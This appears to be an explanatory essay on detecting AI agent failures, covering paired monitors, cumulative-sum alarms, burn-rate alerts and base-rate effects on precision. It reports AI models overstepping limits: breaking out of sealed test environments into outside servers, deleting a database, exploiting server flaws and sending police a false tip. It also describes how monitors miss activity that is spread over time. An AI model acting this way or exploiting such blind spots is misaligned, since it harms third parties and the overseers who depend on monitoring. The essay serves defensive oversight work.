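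An agent that opens bank accounts handles identity documents and credit histories, so a full log of its work is a second store of sensitive data. Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared log format to include, from the start, rules on what companies record, who can read it and how long they keep it. They also point out that several companies may hold parts of one agent's record without sharing them.

People outside those companies usually have no access. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server, the owner can't read the agent's instructions or reasoning and has to work from the server's records.

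## The case for using both

The company that runs an agent can read its instructions but may not know that it broke into someone else's server, while the server's owner can see only the break-in. Supporters of combined monitoring want to join these two kinds of evidence, and they expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes. After the intrusions by its models, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When outside organisations test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to monitor each model's thinking, actions and network activity, and to end the test if the model exceeds its permitted scope.

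A company with two monitors also has to decide what to do when only one of them raises an alarm.

### One alarm or two

Suppose the imaginary company improves its new-host counter until it misses 20% of incidents and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, then adds a direct monitor with the same error rates. Suppose also that the two monitors err independently, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

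If the company responds when either monitor fires, it misses an incident only when both monitors do, which happens 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. False alarms nearly double, to just under 2% of normal hours. If the company waits until both fire, it catches only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of incidents and misses the other 36%. But the chance of both raising a false alarm in the same normal hour is only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

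| The company responds when | Incidents missed | Normal hours with a false alarm | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only monitor fires | 20% | 1% | 1 every four days |
| Either of two monitors fires | 4% | 2% | 1 every two days |
| Both monitors fire | 36% | 0.01% | 1 every 14 months |

Both rules do better than moving the threshold of a single monitor. If the monitor's readings follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, it would still miss about 13% of incidents with a threshold low enough to give false alarms in 2% of normal hours, and it would miss about 71% with a threshold high enough to cut false alarms to 0.01%. The second monitor improves on these figures because it adds information.

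It makes sense to respond to either alarm when checking takes little effort or an incident would be grave, and to wait for both when the response is itself disruptive, such as shutting down every agent. A company can also combine the two rules by investigating after one alarm and stopping the agents after both.

### When monitors fail together

The 4% figure holds only if the two monitors' misses are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose that 10% of incidents happen on a supplier's computers, where the company has installed neither monitor, and that the monitors' misses are independent elsewhere. If each monitor still misses 20% of incidents overall, together they miss about 11%, almost three times as many as before. If they missed exactly the same incidents, the second monitor would catch nothing new.

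False alarms can coincide too, since a new research project might change both the agents' traffic and their behaviour. If one in ten of each monitor's false alarms has a shared cause like this, both monitors will give false alarms in about 0.11% of normal hours, eleven times the rate for independent monitors.

Two monitors of the same kind are likely to share blind spots because they use the same evidence. The offline monitor that accepted a model's claim to be in a simulation flagged only about 1% of that model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A second monitor that read the same reasoning could easily make the same mistake. The new-host counter could not make it, because it has no access to the reasoning. A direct monitor can flag an attack that involves too few connections to raise the count noticeably. An effect-based monitor and a direct one therefore probably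 share fewer blind spots than two monitors of the same kind, although this is an inference from what each measures.

Using two monitors with different inputs can help even when both are direct. Auto mode doesn't see the agent's own messages, but the offline monitor does, and each missed a different one of Anthropic's three main incidents. Responding to an alert from either monitor would have caught all three, while waiting for alerts from both would have caught only one. Three incidents are too few to estimate how often the monitors overlap.

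An effect-based monitor and a direct one can still fail together if nobody checks either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the company and Irregular, the partner that built the test environments, could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Both monitors could also fail if they store their records on a machine that the agent can alter.

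### Screening before confirmation

Running two monitors on every case is expensive when one is a language model that reads long transcripts. It is cheaper to screen every case with a simple monitor and pass only a small share to the expensive one. *CloudAnoAgent* (2025) applies this idea to cloud services. A fast detector looks for anomalies in numerical measurements, and a language model reads the event logs for context, which reduces false alarms.

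This design follows the rule of waiting for both monitors, except that the review never examines cases the screen doesn't flag. The review therefore can't catch anything the screen misses, however accurate the review is.

The original new-host counter, with an average of 40 and a normal spread of 10, can serve as a screen. Suppose a language model reads the transcripts from each hour the counter flags, and that it misses 20% of the incidents it reviews and wrongly flags 1% of normal hours, independently of the counter.

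| Hours sent for review | Normal hours reviewed | Incidents missed by the screen | Incidents missed in total | Normal hours with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0% | 20% | 1% |
| Count of 40 or more | 50% | 2.3% | 21.8% | 0.5% |
| Count of 50 or more | 15.9% | 15.9% | 32.7% | 0.16% |
| Count of 60 or more | 2.3% | 50% | 60% | 0.02% |

The company's engineers chose an alarm threshold of 60 because people had to investigate every alarm. That would be a poor threshold for a screen, because half of all incidents would never reach the review. A threshold of 40 halves the reading and raises the miss rate by less than two percentage points. A screen should usually have a lower threshold than an alarm, since a false alarm at this stage only adds some reading.

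The review can also discard real incidents, as auto mode's second stage did when it let through dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. Human reviewers make this mistake too. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its models' training environments, and it found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

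### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day the company had found three incidents, involving six runs.

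The search was fast, but it left out a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The overlooked transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which no review of the original 141,006 runs could have found.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It screened them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet), and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the screen flagged. This search found the same four incidents, covering seven runs, and no others of similar or greater severity.

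The screen filtered out about 472 million transcripts that Claude would otherwise have read. But only about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts it passed on belonged to a known incident, an extreme example of how rare incidents lead to low precision.

Finding all seven known runs again is a useful but small check. A search that caught only two thirds of such runs would still have a 6% chance of finding all seven. Four of the seven runs were repeats of one test in which Claude attacked the same company. Anthropic also already knew about all four incidents when it designed the search.

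A company can estimate how many incidents a screen misses by reviewing a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. This works poorly when incidents are extremely rare. If one unflagged transcript in 50 million contained an incident, a random sample of a million would have a 98% chance of containing none. Planting transcripts of simulated incidents among the real transcripts would be a better test, as long as the simulated incidents differed from those the company already knew about.

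The result also covers only serious incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports milder cases, such as Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* describes a model that sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall a person it could not have seen. According to a White House statement that Ghaffary quotes, Anthropic discovered the cases in late September, after it had published the results of the large search. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the four incidents, so they don't contradict those results, but they show that a search can find no further serious incidents while many lesser failures remain undiscovered.

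The large search has features of both kinds of monitoring. It used transcripts, which are a direct monitor's evidence, but searched them for traces of an outside effect, contact with the internet. Such a search can miss contact when an agent runs a program that connects to a server without printing the address. It can also raise a false alarm when an agent reads a web address in documentation but never visits the site. Network logs would help in both cases because they record the connections themselves, and the transcripts could then show which agent made a connection and why.

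### Google's layered detection

Anthropic searched old records, but the same design can work while agents are running. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that uses statistical models to flag unusual sessions and a language model to evaluate them. Another layer can examine individual tool calls when a case needs closer study.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example in which a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session may produce no errors and break no explicit rule. The statistical layer flags it for the number of repeated calls. The language model then reads the exchange, classifies it as systematic scraping, and reports a critical problem with a probability of 95%.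 It also recommends a remedy, such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

Whether this is an incident depends on whether the user had permission to copy the catalogue. Google is working on a way for customers to describe what counts as an anomaly in their own business and test that description on past traffic.

The service analyses logs separately from the agent's work, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the action that raised the alarm. A customer can program the agent to block later tool calls once the severity and probability of a finding pass chosen thresholds. That would help against scraping, which takes many calls, but not against a single command that deletes a database. A session containing such a command might also look statistically normal, and then the language model would never read it.

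Google's companion service could catch some of what this one misses. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for bulk deletion, scanning other computers, and copying data out of the organisation. Some watch programs in the agent's environment and are direct monitors. Others use database audit logs, which is closer to effect-based monitoring. Both services send their findings to the same console, so a customer who responds to every finding follows the rule of acting on either alarm. Google's documentation gives no miss or false alarm rates for either service, so it is hard to judge how much using both helps.

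### What combination costs

Two monitors produce more alarms for people to investigate. Sidhu and colleagues warn that it may become harder to balance sensitivity against this burden as AI systems and their monitors grow. Staff also have to work out which alarms belong together. In the earlier example, an agent read a hidden instruction at 9:00, but the new-host counter only raised its alarm at 12:00. A direct monitor might have fired at 9:01. If the company responds only when both alarms come from the same hour, it will never respond to this incident. It could instead match the counter's alarm with any direct alarm from the same hour or the two hours before. With the error rates in the first table, that would triple the false alarms, from 0.01% of normal hours to about 0.03%.

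Combining monitors also means keeping more data. Google's anomaly detection works only if the customer's logs include the prompts and responses as well as the technical record. Companies may also need to keep these logs for months, since Anthropic was searching in August for evidence of an incident from January. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logs of user data raise privacy concerns even when a company replaces names with pseudonyms or aggregates the records.

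Responsibility can also become unclear. If a company's network staff get the counter's alarms and its AI team gets the direct monitor's, each group may assume the other is investigating. The same thing can happen between companies. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection in its tests to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed the connection until the July review. Under Anthropic's new guidance, whoever runs a test must monitor it continuously, give the monitor a description of what the model is allowed to do, and make sure a violation alerts a person. The guidance does not apply to customers who use Anthropic's models with the normal safeguards, so they have to decide for themselves who monitors what.

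## How detection delay trades against false alarms

The new-host counter described so far compares each hour's count with a fixed threshold, without using earlier counts. This wastes evidence when a failure continues. Suppose an agent contacts ten extra hosts an hour for two days, raising the average hourly count from 40 to 50. About five in six counts still fall below the alarm threshold of 60, but the 48 counts together are far too high to be due to chance. The company could wait until it was almost certain that something was wrong, but the agent would keep scanning in the meantime. Whether the company can detect failures from their effects soon enough therefore depends largely on how long it has to wait for sufficient evidence.

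Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Readings arrive one by one, and at some unknown moment their distribution changes. After each reading, the monitor either raises an alarm or waits for the next. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the field to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. It describes the basic conflict between a "trigger-happy" monitor, which stops the process before anything has changed, and a cautious one, which lets a real change continue undetected.

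Any monitor that runs long enough will raise a false alarm, so the usual measure of false alarms is G, the mean time between them when nothing is wrong. With its threshold of 60, the counter has a G of about 44 hours.

### The cumulative-sum rule

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total of the evidence for a change. To use Page's rule, the company first converts each count into x, the number of standard deviations above the normal average. With an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, a count of 50 gives x = 1 and a count of 35 gives x = −0.5. The company then chooses d, the size of the shift it wants to detect, in the same units. Ten extra hosts an hour is a shift of d = 1. The total S starts at zero, and after each hour the monitor updates it:

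S = max(0, S + d·x − d²/2)

The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h.

The term d·x − d²/2 is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading if the shift has happened divided by its probability if it has not. When d is 1, the term equals x − 0.5. A count of 45, halfway between the two averages, therefore adds nothing to S, while a higher count raises S and a lower one reduces it. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios, so S combines the evidence from all the recent hours.

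Taking the maximum with zero handles the unknown starting time of the change. Without it, S would fall far below zero during a quiet month, and after a real change it would take many hours to climb back to zero. Each time S returns to zero, the monitor in effect discards the earlier readings and starts again.

In this example, h is 5 and an agent begins scanning in hour 4:

| Hour | New hosts | Change in evidence (x − 0.5) | S |
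|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 46 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 33 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 52 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 49 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 58 | +1.3 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 47 | +0.2 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 56 | +1.1 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 44 | −0.1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 57 | +1.2 | 4.8 |
| 11 | 51 | +0.6 | 5.4 |

The alarm sounds at the end of hour 11, after eight hours of scanning. No single count reached 60, so the original counter would not have raised an alarm.

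JMP, a maker of statistics software, has calculated how much this helps on average. A conventional chart that flags any reading more than three standard deviations from normal gives a false alarm every 370 readings and takes 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A cumulative-sum chart with h = 5 gives a false alarm every 465 readings and detects the same shift in about 10. Both charts detect falls as well as rises. A company that cared only about rises could drop half of the cumulative-sum chart, and would then get a false alarm about every 930 readings.

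### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden showed that Page's rule is close to the best possible. No rule has the shortest delay for every possible starting time, so Lorden compared rules by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the change comes at the worst moment, after the most misleading readings. For Page's rule, that is when S is at zero. Lorden proved that as G grows, the ratio of this delay to the smallest worst-case delay that any rule with the same G can achieve approaches 1. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that G need not be large. If the company sets h to give exactly the G it wants, no other rule with that G has a shorter worst-case delay.

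Part of Lorden's argument also explains how long detection takes. It involves starting a new test every hour. Each test compares "a shift began this hour" with "nothing has changed", and raises an alarm if the evidence ever favours a shift by G to 1. When nothing has changed, each test has at most a 1 in G chance of ever raising an alarm, and Lorden showed that the mean time until the first alarm is then at least G hours. When a shift does occur, the test that started in that hour must accumulate evidence of log(G) to raise an alarm, where log is the natural logarithm. Page's rule with h = log(G) is equivalent to running all these tests at once.

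If D is the average evidence that each reading adds after the change, the delay is therefore roughly

delay ≈ log(G) / D

For a shift of d standard deviations, D is d²/2.

The proofs assume that readings are independent, that the company knows both distributions, and that the change is sudden and lasting. Real monitors rarely meet these assumptions. The new-host counter's readings are probably not independent, because a research project that raises the count at 10:00 will probably still raise it at 11:00. If half of each hour's deviation from normal carries over into the next hour, D falls to a third of its value and the delay triples. A company that ignored the carry-over and left h at 5 would also get more false alarms than it had planned for.

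The company is also unlikely to know the shift size d in advance. Lorden showed that a more elaborate rule, which searches over possible shift sizes, achieves the same approximate delay for each of them. It is simpler to choose one value and accept some loss of speed when it is wrong. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that a rule tuned to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones, and vice versa. In JMP's calculations, a chart tuned to a shift of 1 takes 38 readings to detect a shift of 0.5, while a chart tuned to 0.5, with a similar rate of false alarms, would take about 31. That difference is tolerable, but the chart tuned to 1 needs 139 readings, or nearly six days of hourly counts, to detect a shift of 0.25.

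If the company can at least set limits on what normal and abnormal traffic look like, it can design for the hardest case within them. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows that, under certain conditions, a cumulative sum built for the least favourable pair of distributions gives the best worst-case guarantee. When the real change is easier to see, this rule takes longer to detect it than the ideal rule would.

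### Rarer false alarms are cheap, weak signals are expensive

The table applies the delay formula to the new-host counter. The last column shows the average delay if the company instead compared each hour's count separately with a fixed threshold of about 71, which also gives one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

| Extra hosts per hour | d | Delay with G = 1,000 hours | Delay with G = 10,000 hours | Delay with a fixed threshold, G = 1,000 hours |
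|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 3.5 hours | 4.6 hours | 7 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 14 hours | 18 hours | 55 hours |
| 5 | 0.5 | 55 hours | 74 hours | 210 hours |

A G of 1,000 hours means a false alarm about every six weeks, and a G of 10,000 hours means one about every 14 months. At d = 1, making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than five hours to the delay, because D grows only with the logarithm of G. Halving the shift adds about 41 hours, because D depends on the square of d.

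This trade-off is much milder than the one for single hours, where a higher threshold made the counter miss far more incidents. When an incident continues, the company can require stronger evidence and get it by waiting a little longer.

The formula is only a first approximation, and here it overestimates the delay. Setting h to log(G), or about 6.9, guarantees at most one false alarm in 1,000 hours on average, but in practice a threshold of about 5 is enough. For d = 1, JMP gives a delay of 10 readings, compared with about 14 from the formula. For d = 0.5, a closer approximation gives 31 hours rather than 55. Halving the signal therefore triples the delay at this G, and the factor approaches four only as false alarms become rarer. Raising G from 1,000 to 10,000 hours adds less than five hours of delay at d = 1 by either method.

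Counting every minute instead of every hour would change little. Each minute's count carries only about a sixtieth of the information in an hourly count, so evidence would accumulate at the same speed.

### From the failure to the alarm

An effect-based monitor's total delay is the effect lag plus the time needed to recognise the effect:

total delay ≈ effect lag + log(G) / D

In the earlier example, an agent read a hidden instruction at 9:00 and contacted its first outside server at 11:30. If it then contacted ten extra hosts an hour, the company could expect an alarm about 16.5 hours after the failure began. Only 2.5 of those hours would be effect lag. An effect that appears immediately doesn't help much if normal variation hides it.

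Effects further from the failure tend to take longer to detect, because less of the signal reaches them and unrelated events add noise. Suppose an agent starts corrupting 20 customer records an hour. A program that compares the database with a backup finds all 20, against a normal hourly variation of 10 in legitimate corrections, so d is 2. Only one affected customer in ten contacts the support desk, which adds two complaints an hour against a normal variation of four in unrelated complaints, so d is 0.5. With G at 1,000 hours, the formula gives a delay of 3.5 hours for the database comparison and 55 hours for the complaints, before adding the time customers take to notice.

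Monitoring several effects together can recover some of that loss. If two measurements vary independently and each shifts by d = 1, their evidence adds up, so D doubles and the delay halves to about seven hours. The same calculation applies to a direct monitor, and whether it is faster depends on how clearly the agent's actions stand out from its ordinary work.

How much delay a company can accept depends on what it can still do when the alarm comes. In *Physical AI*, a survey of AI in robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) define lead time as the interval between an alarm and the failure it predicts, and argue that evaluators should report it alongside misses and false alarms. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates each robot monitor together with the response it triggers. An alarm is useful only if an effective response is still available and worth carrying out, so its value can depend on the recovery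 procedure.

Supporters of watching consequences therefore have a strong case when harm builds up over days. A delay of 14 hours would matter little if an agent overcharged customers slightly for a month, but detection that slow would be useless for the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

### Incidents that end before the alarm

The delay formula also assumes that the change lasts until the monitor detects it. If the agent stops before then, S falls back towards zero and the monitor misses the incident instead of detecting it late.

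For the counter with G near 1,000 hours, an incident has a good chance of lasting long enough to be detected if its duration in hours, multiplied by d²/2, reaches about 5. To reach that level, an incident that lasts one hour must add about 32 hosts to the count, one that lasts four hours must add about 16 an hour, and one that lasts a day must add six or seven an hour. An incident that adds ten hosts an hour for five hours typically raises S by only 2.5, half the required amount, so most such incidents would go undetected.

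Detection also depends on how an agent spreads its activity over time. An agent that contacted 100 extra hosts in one hour would set off the alarm at once, but if it contacted the same 100 over two days, the total evidence would be only about 1.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) found the same problem on a far shorter time scale. It studied monitors that read a language model's answer as it appears and try to flag the moment when the model starts making things up. Delay is measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces. These are direct monitors, but the same mathematics applies. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the delay formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens on average when it succeeded, and it succeeded only 24% of the time.

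The invented passages averaged about 11 tokens. In Itkin's statistical model of the text, about two thirds of them are no longer than that, so an alarm at the detector's average delay would come after many of them had ended. Averaging the delay over successful detections alone therefore makes the detectors look faster than they are. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the detectors' average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Comparisons of effect-based monitors by detection time need a similar correction.

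Itkin also measured how much each part of the detector reduced the delay. A simple detector that judged each token separately had a delay of 30.8 tokens. A better method of scoring each token cut this by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating the scores with a cumulative sum cut it by another 4.5. Even the best detector used less than a quarter of the information that Itkin estimated was available in each token. These results fit the formula, in which D matters far more than fine adjustments to the alarm rule. A company with a slow monitor should probably look for a cleaner measurement before refining the statistic it computes.

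### Sequential monitoring of language models in practice

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should monitor deployed language models in this way, with running alarms on quantities such as the rate of invented facts or refusals. Xie also explains that the classical guarantees may not carry over, because users adapt their questions to earlier answers, developers update the model, and the documents it retrieves change. As a result, the readings are not independent and do not come from one stable distribution, even when nothing has gone wrong.

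*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed alarm rules on conversations with GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule detected a planned deterioration in 6 of 18 conversations with the first model and 1 of 18 with the second. A simpler threshold rule, using a different score, detected it in 11 and 16 of the 18, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without any planned change.

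Part of the delay came from the monitor's design. It averaged its readings over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. The samples are small, but they suggest that a rule proven optimal may not perform well on whatever score a company has. The theorem covers a known shift in independent readings, but in these conversations the shift was not known and the readings were not independent.

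People are slow and expensive judges of whether a model's answers are right, so a monitor that depends on them receives little information per day. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human judgments with a second model's assessments of the remaining answers. In a test where the questions became too hard for the monitored model partway through, the method shortened the average time to an alarm and kept the false alarm rate below its 15% target. In the delay formula, the second model raises D without changing the threshold. The test used a question-answering model with simulated deterioration, so it doesn't show how much time the method would save on effects such as complaints or lost money.

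Some of these difficulties come from the choice of what counts as normal, and tests that tolerate harmless change can reduce them.

### Burn-rate alerts

Engineers who run large websites face the same conflict between speed and false alarms, and they have a practical method that doesn't require a statistical model of the readings. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in Google's site reliability workbook, starts from a service level objective (SLO), a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the failures the company will tolerate. The burn rate is how fast the service is using up that budget. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, at 10 it lasts three days, and during a total outage it lasts 43 minutes.

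The chapter judges alerts by four measures:

- Precision here counts an alert as correct only if it points to a significant event, meaning one that uses a large part of the budget.
- Recall is the share of significant events that cause an alert. A recall of 90% means that 10% of them are misses.
- Detection time is how long the alert takes to arrive.
- Reset time is how long the alert keeps firing after the problem ends. A long reset time can confuse engineers or hide a new problem.

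Google's *How to alert on SLOs* says that no alert can have perfect precision, recall, detection time and reset time all at once, and its simple designs show why. An alert on the error rate over the last ten minutes detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but it could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly target. Averaging over 36 hours gives better precision and still detects a total outage in about two minutes, but the alert then keeps firing for 36 hours after the outage ends.

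An alert can instead fire only after errors have persisted for a set time, but this design handles short incidents especially badly. In Google's example, the alert requires ten minutes of continuous errors, and the service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. The alert never fires, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget.

Google's preferred design checks the burn rate over two windows at once. The long window shows that failures have used a significant part of the budget, and the short window shows that they are still happening. One recommended rule pages an engineer when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the last hour and the last five minutes. The threshold is 14.4 because an hour at that rate uses 2% of a 30-day budget.

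Suppose the online shop described earlier has a target of 99.9% successful purchases. A burn rate of 14.4 then corresponds to a failure rate of 1.44%. At 10:00 a faulty update makes 15% of purchases fail, where almost none failed before. The five-minute average passes 1.44% within half a minute. The one-hour average takes longer:

60 minutes × 1.44% / 15% ≈ 5.8 minutes

The page therefore goes out just before 10:06. If engineers reverse the update at 10:10, the five-minute average falls below the limit by about 10:15 and the alert stops. The alert would have continued until about 11:04 with the one-hour window alone.

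A total outage would trigger the same alert in 52 seconds, and a failure rate of 2% would trigger it in 43 minutes. A steady failure rate of 1% would never trigger it, so Google adds slower rules. One pages an engineer when the burn rate exceeds 6 over both the past six hours and the past 30 minutes. It would catch the 1% failure rate after about 3.6 hours. A 40-second total outage would trigger neither rule. Google accepts such misses because outages this short use little of the budget.

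Halving the failure rate only doubles the detection time here, whereas halving d roughly quadruples it for a cumulative sum with a high G. The shop handles so many purchases that chance hardly affects its failure rate, and the only delay is the time it takes for enough failures to accumulate to matter. Chance has more effect when there are few events. If agents issue ten refunds an hour and one goes wrong, the failure rate for that hour is 10%, and that mistake uses about 14% of the monthly error budget for a 99.9% target. The rule would therefore page someone for every wrong refund.

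For services with little traffic, Google suggests grouping related services or generating artificial requests. A company could likewise give its agents test refund requests with known answers. But if a fault affects only real customers, successful test cases dilute the evidence of it, for agents as well as for services. Grouping can also hide the complete failure of one small service. Google concedes that an alert on the error rate comes too late if each mistake is serious enough to justify an investigation.

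Some reliability targets leave no time for an alert. With a target of 99.999%, a total outage uses the whole month's error budget in 26 seconds, possibly before the monitoring system has collected its next reading. Google's remedy is to release a change to 1% of users first, so that a change that fails completely would take 43 minutes to use the budget. A company could similarly limit how many accounts an agent can alter or how much it can spend in an hour. Such a limit reduces the harm an agent can do before the alarm, though it doesn't shorten the detection delay.

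## Why most alarms can be false when incidents are rare

The new-host counter makes one decision an hour, so with a threshold of 60 it raises only three or four false alarms a week. A company that wants to know which agent went wrong has to judge each agent session separately, and it may have a million sessions a week. With that many sessions, false alarms can far outnumber the few real incidents even if the false-alarm rate is tiny. The problem affects direct monitors as much as effect-based ones, and most of the recent evidence comes from direct monitors.

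### From three rates to precision

Let p be the base rate, t the detection rate (the share of incidents that the monitor catches) and f the false-alarm rate (the share of normal sessions that it wrongly flags). A randomly chosen session has a chance of p × t of containing an incident and setting off the alarm. It has a chance of (1 − p) × f of being normal and setting off the alarm anyway. Precision is the first of these chances divided by their sum:

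precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 10 of a million weekly sessions contain incidents, and the monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal sessions. It then raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 0.9%. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 normal sessions.

| Normal sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms a week | True alarms a week | Precision |
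|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 1 in 111,000 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Catching more incidents barely helps. A monitor that caught all ten and still flagged 0.1% of normal sessions would have a precision of 1%.

A test set with many incidents can hide this problem. If half of its sessions contained incidents, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that scores based on precision are a poor guide to performance in real use because benchmarks contain far more misuse than ordinary traffic. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that, even on benchmarks, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from agent safety monitors were false. The share would presumably be higher where unsafe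 sessions are rarer.

Accuracy, the share of all sessions that a monitor classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of the million sessions correctly, while the monitor in the example classifies 99.9% correctly. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure because it gives correctly raising no alarm, which has no value, the same weight as detecting an attack.

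### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* brought the argument into computer security around 2000 by applying Bayes' rule to programs that look for break-ins. Axelsson imagined an office with a few dozen users, one security officer, and computers that write a million log records a day. If two attempted intrusions a day each left traces in ten records, they would account for 2 of the day's 100,000 ten-record events. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%, and one that caught 70% would have a precision of 58%. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day and a precision of at most 2%, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention.

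Axelsson concluded that these detectors are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms, and compared the required false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, including every one that worked by flagging unusual behaviour. Some that looked for known attacks came close to the required rate, but detection rates in one large test fell sharply when the attacks were new. Axelsson acknowledged that the daily figures were assumptions, because measurements of how often intrusions occur were hard to find.

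More than two decades later, Erbacher found little improvement and calculated how many analysts would be needed to check the false alarms. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day takes in about 120 million packets (small units of data) an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, so the organisation would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. This number is absurdly high partly because the detector judges each packet separately, and Erbacher notes that the problem is less severe for whole sessions.

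### Snowflake's review of its own alarms

Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published one of the few counts of this kind for AI agents. Its detector reads the record of an agent's session, including the user's request, the agent's actions and their results, so it is a direct monitor. Staff reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in the company's internal data:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
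|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision on these sessions was therefore at least 3.4%, and would be 8% if every unresolved case were real. Most false alarms came from legitimate work that looked risky, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector's confidence was a poor guide to which alarms were real.

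The review doesn't measure misses, because nobody reviewed the sessions that the detector had not flagged. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated either, because Snowflake doesn't report how many sessions the detector read. The detector would have wrongly flagged about 6% of normal sessions if it read 10,000 sessions, and about 0.06% if it read a million. Snowflake declines to present the figures as accuracy in production. The 21 confirmed cases also include people deliberately misusing an agent, so fewer than 21 may be failures of the AI system.

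### Judging larger units

One reply to Axelsson is to make fewer decisions. Suppose the million sessions come from 10,000 agents with 100 sessions each, and the company judges each agent once a week. If the ten incidents involve ten different agents, the base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

This alone does not improve precision. A normal agent has 100 sessions a week, each of which can set off a false alarm, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The company would wrongly flag about 950 agents, and precision would stay below 1%. Gao (2026) gives the same warning about AI agents in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If each event has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a task with ten independent events has a 40% chance of at least one.

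In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so fewer episodes contain one than if they were independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor set to flag 5% of an agent's harmless calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one, but only 59% did. Stopping the agent at every flag would still interrupt far too many episodes, so the threshold for stopping an agent has to be stricter than the one for reviewing a call.

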